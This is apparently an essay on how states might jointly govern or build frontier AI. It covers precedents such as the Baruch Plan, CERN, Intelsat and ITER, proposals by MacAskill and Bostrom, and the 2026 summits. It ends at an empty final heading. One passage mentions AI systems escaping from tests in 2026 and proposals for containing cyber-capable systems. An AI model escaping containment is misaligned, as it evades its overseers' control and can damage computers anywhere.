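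## Setting up a neutral body that builds frontier AI

No international organisation has trained a frontier AI model, but governments have tried to put other powerful or expensive technologies under joint ownership. The United States proposed this for nuclear energy in 1946, but the proposal failed. Later, groups of states built particle accelerators, communications satellites and a fusion reactor together, with very different rules on voting, funding and access.

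### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not reliably catch a state using its own nuclear plants to make bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. States and companies could do only the safer work, under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no great lead, because its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

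The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

Under the American plan, the Authority would take over mines and plants in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system worked. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing bombs within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out the controls separately.

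Each order left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

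A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and expected Washington's friends to have a majority in the Authority. But a joint AI project would face the same sequencing problem when it asked members to stop training frontier models elsewhere. China could catch up if American companies stopped first, while American companies would keep the best models if China gave up its own effort first. Both sides would be less exposed if they took small steps at the same time, with a check after each.

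### CERN: open science and the break with Russia

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, started in 1954 with 12 member states and now has 25. Its founders chose Geneva because it was central, already hosted international organisations and lay in a neutral country. The canton's voters backed the choice in a referendum.

Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, regardless of how much it pays. Members contribute more than 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year in total, with shares based on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth. Equal voting protects small members, and the large ones have accepted it because the council usually seeks consensus and no member's security depends on its decisions.

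CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A member loses little when others see the same data, and the accelerator stays at the laboratory when visiting scientists leave. CERN has applied this approach to AI for physics. In October 2026 it agreed with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a model of particle collisions. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* quotes a CERN official who wants the whole physics community to share the results. A general-purpose frontier model is much harder to share, because companies and armies want it and its weights are easy to copy.

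CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its council suspended Russia's observer status and let the cooperation agreement with Russia end on 30 November 2024. This affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutes. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation at Dubna, near Moscow.

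CERN had never promised to stay out of its members' disputes. Nearly all of them are European, and most had taken Ukraine's side. CERN's peaceful purpose and location in Switzerland were not enough to make it neutral. A joint AI laboratory would face stronger pressure to expel a rival country, since doing so would also deprive that country of something useful in war.

### Intelsat: votes that followed use

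Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent for a valuable technology that one country dominates. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) recommends Intelsat's early years as a model for governing AI.

The United States could have built the network alone in the early 1960s, but it chose a joint one, mainly to win a visible success against the Soviet Union and gain influence in developing countries. European governments considered a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

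Under the interim agreements of 1964, members invested in the system, paid to use it and received a return on their capital. Negotiators based each member's share of the votes on its expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but could not block them alone. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

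Intelsat built its network quickly, launching the first satellite in 1965 and covering every continent by 1969. COMSAT, a private company set up under an American law, managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology.

The allies accepted American dominance partly because the first agreements were temporary. The permanent terms, agreed in 1971 and in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and ended COMSAT's management after a transition. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

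Intelsat was open to many countries but not neutral between the superpowers. The Soviet Union stayed out and started a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. The renegotiation would also be hard to repeat with AI. The United States still needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic in 1971, but a state that already controlled extremely capable AI might not need its partners.

### ITER: rivals who stayed

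ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows that rivals can keep building something together during a serious conflict. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The European Union covers about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each. Members contribute mostly by supplying parts made in their own factories, and all may use the resulting know-how.

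Russia remained a member after 2022 and continued to deliver parts. Several features of the project probably helped keep it in. Each member gets all of the knowledge for a fraction of the cost, commercial fusion power is still far off, and the machine can't work without parts that only one member is making. The agreement also requires a member that leaves to pay its share of the construction cost.

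The same arrangement made the project slow. Seven members had to make parts that fitted together, and faults in some parts delayed the whole machine. The members signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor in about ten years. Under the 2024 plan, research starts in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. The cost has grown from an early estimate of about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Fusion research can continue despite such a delay, but a frontier AI project that ran even two years late would probably have little to offer.

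### An American-led project on the Intelsat model

MacAskill applies the Intelsat model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

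The project would own the models and hire one or more companies to build them. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP. Countries that ignored the limit would lose AI-related trade.

MacAskill calls this unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong. The voting rules are worth working through anyway, because small changes in them decide who is in control. He divides the shares, and with them the votes, as follows:

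- 52 points for the United States
- 15 points for the other eight founders together
- 10 points for all countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the limit on training
- 23 points for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the requirement that founders agree.

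The table assumes that all 100 points carry votes and that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of about 1.9 points.

| Coalition in favour | Points | Founders | Main proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4 | 6 | Fails | Fails |
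| The same six founders and buyers with 6 points | 67.4 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and buyers with all 23 points | 75 | 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can block any major decision. Under the main proposal, any four founders can too, even if they hold only 7.5 points between them. Countries outside the founding group have at most 33 points together, so they cannot block anything the founders agree on, even if China buys all 23 points on sale.

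American control is even stronger if some shares carry no votes. The 23 points go on sale in stages, so only 77 exist at the start. The United States then has 52 of 77, or 67.5 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The same happens later if companies buy almost all of the 23 points. The founders' condition in the main proposal would still protect the allies, but the draft treaty does not include that protection. The draft also treats amendments as ordinary major decisions, so the United States could rewrite the treaty alone. A charter could prevent this by including unsold and non-voting shares in the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority.

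MacAskill adds a physical safeguard that would let leaders of all the founding members shut down the data centres. He argues that Washington would reject a plan that gave it much less control, and he may be right. But the plan is for a coalition of American allies, and China would have good reason to see it that way. Under the draft, the permanent terms could also be put off until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the allies might have little left to bargain with.

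### A company open to foreign shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model that needs no new international organisation. One or more companies would build AGI under the law of their host state, probably the United States, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps with a cap of 20 percent for any one country. Each company would own its model weights and could place some of its data centres abroad.

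Ownership would not necessarily bring control. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. China could therefore receive a large part of the profits and have almost no say.

Bostrom mainly argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution that governments might invent for AGI. Investors in many countries would want to defend the company's rights, and a rival that shared in the profits would have less reason to sabotage it. He adds that a project owned by the American government would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States.

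Bostrom concedes that shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own programmes. The host state could also stop the company from selling a product or make it shut down development. He wants the host to promise not to nationalise the company, but he expects its huge profits and military importance to make nationalisation tempting. The host would be most tempted to break its promise just when foreign shareholders needed it. The United States can already block foreign investments or limit the investors' votes on security grounds, so even the first step would probably need a change of policy.

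### Coalitions of middle powers

Other designs leave out both leading countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computers but cannot stay at the frontier alone. It suggests a few core sites, with more computing power spread among the members. Members would contribute money or resources, and appointed managers would be free to act quickly. The founders would decide the voting rules, and whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

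Events in 2026 gave these countries a stronger motive. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how Anthropic gave European organisations access to its Claude Mythos 5 model on 2 June so that they could find weaknesses in their own software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, an order it lifted on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that a country without its own models depends on a foreign government's permission to use one.

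On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched a smaller, European version of such a body, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory, which will choose its own projects and receive computing time from public machines. The founders have not yet said how they will license the models. Work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* had described what seems to be the same project, with a launch in early 2026, so the project may already be about a year late.

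EFAI does not claim to be neutral. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a way to advance "sovereign" European AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron, speaking about Europe's position in AI at the conference where EFAI began, said "we want to win this race". A coalition of middle powers may be less threatening to Beijing than an American one, but most of its likely members are American allies and would depend on American chips.

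### Neutral hubs and shared access

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich made the proposal that comes closest to neutrality, which is also the most modest. In an article republished by Diplomatic Courier in June 2019, they suggested a politically neutral hub for basic AI research in Switzerland. It would employ leading researchers, study the risks of AI, develop norms and train other scientists. They did not include voting rules or a budget in the article, or address who would own a model. These gaps would matter more for a frontier laboratory now than they did for basic research in 2019.

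The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 could pay companies to develop suitable systems instead of training models itself. Or it could buy its members access to existing systems, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries. Membership could be a reward for states that accept limits on military AI. The Collaborative could also use its models to repair weak software in power grids and other essential systems.

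| Design | Members | Votes | Weights | Site | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | US and eight allies, then others | By share; US has 52% | Project owns them | Half in the US | No, American-led |
| Bostrom's company | Shareholders worldwide | By class of share | Company owns them | Host state, perhaps others | No, host's law applies |
| Blueprint | Middle powers | Undecided | Founders decide access | A few core sites | Between the US and China, perhaps |
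| EFAI | Seven EU states, open to more | States own the laboratory jointly | Licences undecided | European public computers | No, serves European independence |
| Swiss hub | Researchers from all regions | Not stated | Not stated | Switzerland | Yes, in aim |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Broad coalition, perhaps with exclusions | Not stated | Controlled access | Not stated | Only if the main rivals can join |

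### What it costs to stay near the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues project costs by extending past growth, with training runs becoming 2.4 times as expensive each year and computing clusters 1.9 times.

| Projected cost in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

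They warn that the method is unreliable and that the figures may well be too low. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, who expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. The training projections also exclude salaries, and a developer needs many experiments and failed runs for each success. A leading cluster in 2028 would cost roughly as much as ITER, and a better one would probably replace it within a year or two.

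A joint builder would compete with companies that spend much more than this. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported.

The gap in hardware is also large. In October 2025, the clusters in Epoch AI's data had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe's working AI compute is about a tenth of America's in 2026, and expect a substantial gap to last through 2030. New methods let data centres in different countries share one training run, but nobody has yet shown that the most promising ones work for the largest models.

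EFAI's founders value the first phase at just over €1 billion, which includes computing time and engineering help as well as money. For comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites a 2024 proposal for a "CERN for AI" at €100 billion. The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running without a break. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of an H100 cluster, the yearly total is

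100 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

The five-year total would be about 7 × 10^26, which is less than a single run at the limit in MacAskill's treaty. Newer chips could double or triple the total. That is enough for serious research, but not enough to keep up with the leading companies by doing the same work. The laboratory plans to study models of the physical world and new training methods as well as chatbots.

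### Would a builder behind the frontier matter?

A neutral body that built only weak models could not steady an AI race as Ho and colleagues hoped, and the leading powers would have little reason to listen to it.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership can be useful without leading. The developers DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money, and many hospitals, banks and governments may prefer a reliable model to the most capable one. They argue that talent is less of an obstacle than hardware, because 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or now work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to American companies long ago, many of whom may not want to return.

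The reply makes a convincing case that members would benefit from having a model that no foreign government could switch off and experts who understood how such systems work. It is less convincing about the partnership's influence over the US and Chinese governments. That influence would probably depend on whether the partnership had something the two countries could not easily make themselves.

### Would a builder at the frontier be safe to have?

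If a neutral body succeeded in building frontier AI, others would have reason to seize it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) advises the leaders of a purely American project to prepare for sabotage, military threats, stolen weights and attempts by insiders to take power. An international project would face the same threats, and the home governments of its own staff might be behind some of them.

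The Acheson–Lilienthal committee proposed spreading nuclear plants across countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing them, and MacAskill proposes spreading data centres for similar reasons. This works less well for AI, because a government that seized the computers on its territory and also obtained the model weights could run the best model at once and try to delete or disable the other copies. Keeping the weights safe requires separate preparation, since voting rules can't protect them.

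Power would also be concentrated inside the project. MacAskill wants it to have at least a temporary monopoly, because a developer without competitors could slow down when the technology became dangerous. He argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, since each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This is a fair argument if the other members can block a decision, but it is much weaker under the draft treaty, where the United States alone might hold two-thirds of the votes.

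### Would it speed up the race?

MacAskill accepts that his project would bring AGI sooner, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He thinks a long lead is worth this because it would give the project time to pause. But the lead is useful only if rivals do not respond by racing harder, and China might do so, since it would see an American-led coalition trying to monopolise the technology.

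Bostrom answers that rivals would have an incentive to build their own systems under any realistic plan, but that the incentive would be weaker if they could own shares. A middle-power laboratory would add a competitor, though at EFAI's size the effect on the race would be small. The danger would grow if the laboratory came close to the leaders, who would then have a new reason to hurry.

A joint builder seems likely to reduce competition to build frontier AI only if the main rivals join it or accept limits on their own training. Either way, someone has to check that nobody is training a larger model elsewhere. The builder therefore needs a verification system, which can also work without a joint builder.

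### Joint safety research as a smaller start

States that want to build something together could start with tools for testing and controlling AI. Ho and colleagues also proposed an AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER, that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Members could publish most of the results, because a better test for dangerous behaviour helps everyone who uses it without giving anyone a large military lead.

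The risk of copying would still make it difficult to give researchers access to models, so Ho and colleagues suggest dividing the work by how much access it needs. Researchers can develop many tests by querying a model without access to its weights. They need the weights to study how a model works internally, but an older, less sensitive model is often enough. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that make frontier models, and suggest joint appointments to limit this.

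Such a project would not give its members an independent source of frontier AI, so it would not satisfy governments that fear another cut-off like the one in June 2026. But it could admit both American and Chinese scientists with less risk than any of the larger designs, and an inspectorate could use the tests it produced.

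## Giving rival powers a reason to accept and keep the body

A neutral AI body would depend heavily on powerful outsiders wanting to leave it intact. Its founders can give them more reason to do so by choosing services that both rivals want. Governments' actions in 2026 give some idea of what they would accept. More than 20 leaders asked for an international institution for frontier AI, but the United States rejected global governance of AI, and China had its own organisation to promote.

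### What each party would gain and give up

| Party | Might gain | Would give up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Assurance about Chinese projects, warning of incidents abroad, foreign customers' trust | Secrecy about its lead, control over who tests American models |
| China | Assurance about American projects, a say in standards, perhaps easier access to chips | Secrecy about its chips and methods, freedom to catch up unobserved |
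| AI companies | One test that many countries accept, rules that also bind competitors | Some trade secrets, control over launch dates |
| Other states | Independent information, early warning, some influence | Money, some freedom over their own rules, perhaps American goodwill |

For the two leading powers, the main benefit would be assurance about each other's AI development. Both would probably value this most if they thought they were nearly level. A government that expects to stay far ahead has less use for mutual checks, and one that has fallen behind may want to catch up before the checks begin.

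A chip register would be a particular problem for China because some of the advanced chips there may have arrived in breach of American export controls, and a complete register would include them. Beijing would have little reason to declare those chips unless Washington promised not to use the register for enforcement. American politicians might attack such a promise as an amnesty for smugglers. As a compromise, the register could record where existing chips are but not how they got there.

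Some AI companies have asked for part of what a neutral body would offer. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum with globally accepted testing standards and impartial analysis of risks at the G7 summit in June 2026. A company that already tests its models would save work if one result counted everywhere, and it might also welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Altman's request is therefore not evidence that OpenAI would open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

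In a July statement, many employees of rival AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

### Services that protect the body

Switzerland's services to both sides helped protect it in the Second World War, but a service that both sides want does not always protect the supplier. If one side can keep the service for itself and cut off the other, it has a reason to take control of the supplier.

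A rough rule, invented here for illustration, separates the two situations. Let v be the value of a service to a government, w its value to the rival, and r how much the government minds each unit of the rival's gain. Let e be what the government would still get if it shut the rival out. It benefits from keeping the service open to both only while

v − (r × w) > e

If v and w are both 3 and r is 0.3 for an exchange of warnings about serious AI incidents, the left-hand side is 2.1. If the government shut the rival out, it would lose the rival's reports and keep only those from its own companies, so e might be 1. The government therefore does better to keep the exchange open.

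If v and w are both 5 and r is 0.6 for shared access to a powerful model, the left-hand side is 2. But the model works just as well for a government that has it alone, so e is 5, and that government would prefer to deny the model to its rival.

Under this rule, a crisis could also end an arrangement that worked in calmer times. If tension raised r in the first example from 0.3 to 0.7, the left-hand side would fall to 0.9, and the government would be slightly better off ending the exchange.

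Assurance about a rival is probably the safest service to build on, because neither side can have it unless the other takes part. Incident warnings are nearly as good. Test results are more mixed, because both sides can learn roughly how dangerous a model is from a score, but a detailed account of how the model broke into a computer network could help an attacker. The body could share scores widely and restrict access to the detailed accounts.

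Access to models is the riskiest benefit to offer. In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes the scheme as a way to build cyber defences against rivals like China. President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that could stop working at any moment. That is a good argument for sharing with customers and allies, but he also said democracies wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments. A body that distributed models on those terms could not be neutral towards China.

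### The calls of September and October 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most direct call so far for a new institution. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to co-ordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews.

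*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Dutch government published the call a day later with 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

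Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories established no agency, thresholds or compulsory testing, and left governments to negotiate all of these. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day, in a post that Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces.

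China would also look at who is behind the proposal. Eleven of the 20 signatories belong to NATO, including Finland and Norway. Norway joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, in May 2026, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative* (2026). A neutral institution is still possible, and the others include Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But if a new body drew its first director, headquarters and budget from the NATO members on the list, Beijing would have an easy reason to reject it.

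In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with a narrower job (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). It would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also wanted developers to keep such systems disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

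This narrower mandate may suit rival powers better. An AI system that escapes from a test, as several did in 2026, can damage computers in any country, so each government benefits when its rivals contain their systems properly. A registry would also need much less access than a search for hidden training runs, although it could miss incidents that developers did not report.

Critics doubt that a new body is the right priority. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, says a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in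 October that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

Spielkamp is probably right that enforcement could start sooner, and it need not wait for a treaty. But the United States and China cannot use European law to verify what each other's laboratories are training. Governments would still need some form of international checking for that.

### Paris and Bridgetown

Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 participants on 9 November, mostly by video. The resulting declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and improve early-warning systems.

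The first signatories of the Paris Call were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut down their models, but the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties.

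Even friendly governments wanted different things from the meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but said countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a priority of the country's G20 presidency in 2027. Both countries took part, but neither was among the first signatories.

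Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, Times of Israel, 2026). At the close of the summit he was more cautious, calling on members to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to keep to the schedule.

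In a video message to the same summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris declaration. He also proposed making market access conditional on agreeing to its principles, so a company that refused could lose sales.

### What the United States has been willing to accept

The American government has fairly consistently opposed international authority over AI. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. In September, when Burnham proposed a single set of global principles and standards, President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's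 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Trump's administration has accepted looser arrangements. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, has no formal enforcement mechanism and gives other countries no role. But an American company that gets used to an outside auditor might later accept an international one more readily.

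Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios reported that Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. The different names may reflect different purposes. The American name suggests a shared danger, while the Chinese name could also cover trade and chips.

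The US government seems more willing to exchange information with one rival at a time than to give an international organisation authority over American companies. A neutral body might therefore be more likely to win American support if it began as a service, such as a registry or a testing laboratory, and let each government decide what to do with the results. That would make it weaker, though the IAEA also leaves governments to decide how to respond to its findings.

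### What China has proposed

China has generally argued that the UN should lead on AI governance, and it is more willing than the United States to sign broad international texts. In February 2025 it joined more than 60 countries in endorsing the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The United States and Britain declined, Tech Monitor reports, and Britain cited national security and a lack of clarity about global governance. But the declaration set out principles such as openness and inclusiveness, and did not require any country to admit inspectors.

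In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it was meant to promote practical cooperation on AI, help developing countries and coordinate national rules. They did not propose foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories.

China could gain a good deal from such an organisation even if the United States never joined, by supplying models and training to developing countries and influencing the standards they adopt. A neutral body that offered the same help would compete with China's plan, which might give Beijing a reason to oppose the body. The body could avoid some of this conflict by leaving development aid to others and concentrating on verification, but poorer countries would then have less reason to join.

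The United States would probably not trust a Chinese-hosted organisation, such as the one proposed for Shanghai, to hold information about American models. China has the same problem with an American-led project. For both to accept a verification body, basing it in a third country seems a minimum requirement.

### Britain's institute and the American block

Britain's AI Security Institute shows how much an evaluator can depend on one government. Set up in 2023, it tests many advanced models before release because the companies let it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

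Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all access.

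*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the decision. If the report is right, the block became public and ended within about three weeks. The reversal suggests Washington saw some value in British testing or in good relations with London, but there is too little information to tell which.

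The institute had expertise, money and a friendly government behind it, yet a request alone stopped some of its work. Washington would probably have less patience with an evaluator that also served China. The evaluator would face a similar problem if the Chinese government told its companies to stop co-operating.

A legal right of access would help, because a government would then have to break an agreement openly to block access, instead of making a quiet request. The body could also arrange to test models from several countries, so that one refusal would not leave it without work. It could buy access to models on general sale, but this would not allow testing before release or help with models that only selected organisations can use.

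The American official's reason for the request was that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. This concern should be taken seriously, because a model that can find weaknesses in software may find them in American software first. An agreement could allow for this by giving the developer's own government a short head start, perhaps 14 days, after which the neutral body would receive the model automatically. The fixed deadline would be the important protection, because an open-ended review can become a ban. China would have the same right for Chinese models.

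### Starting without the two leading powers

Middle powers could set up a body without first getting American or Chinese agreement, and make membership worth having. They have already started to co-operate. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 12 November, Britain and Norway said they would strengthen co-operation on AI testing and evaluation by sharing best practice and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no legal obligations. It also says the two countries plan to explore joint work on military AI, which a neutral evaluator would have to keep out of its own work.

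Shared evaluation benefits small countries. Testing a frontier model takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and few countries can afford a large institute of their own. If 20 countries shared one team, a company could also explain its model once instead of 20 times.

Macron's proposal to link these principles to market access would put more pressure on companies. The six countries that first signed the Paris declaration produce about 7 percent of world economic output. A large company might accept a two-week test to keep selling there, but it would probably leave those markets rather than hand over its model weights. The pressure would be much greater if the whole European Union took part. France, Finland and the Netherlands share a single market and common AI rules with the other EU members, so they could not easily impose such a condition on their own. Al Bayan reported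 that the EU had no official representatives at the November meeting.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Its members agreed to stop buying those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which gave outsiders a reason to join. But the United States, a leading producer, had supported the treaty from the beginning. A similar trade restriction for AI would have to work against the leading producer's wishes.

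Market access also affects companies more than governments. An American company might want to take the test, but Washington could forbid it, as the dispute over Britain's institute showed. The United States could also respond to a market rule with tariffs, which Trump has already threatened over other countries' digital regulations.

Dependence on foreign technology may still keep the middle powers interested. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News. She proposed investing where Europe's dependence is most dangerous. Spending on European chips and models could therefore compete with funding for an international evaluator, unless governments see independent testing as part of the same effort.

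A body without the two leading powers, the United States and China, could develop tests, train inspectors and collect incident reports, but it could not verify an agreement between them. If it tied market access to membership, it might also become a bloc that neither wanted to join. It would do better to apply the same test to every model on sale, wherever the developer is based, and leave seats on its governing board for both countries.

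### Starting with a narrow deal between the United States and China

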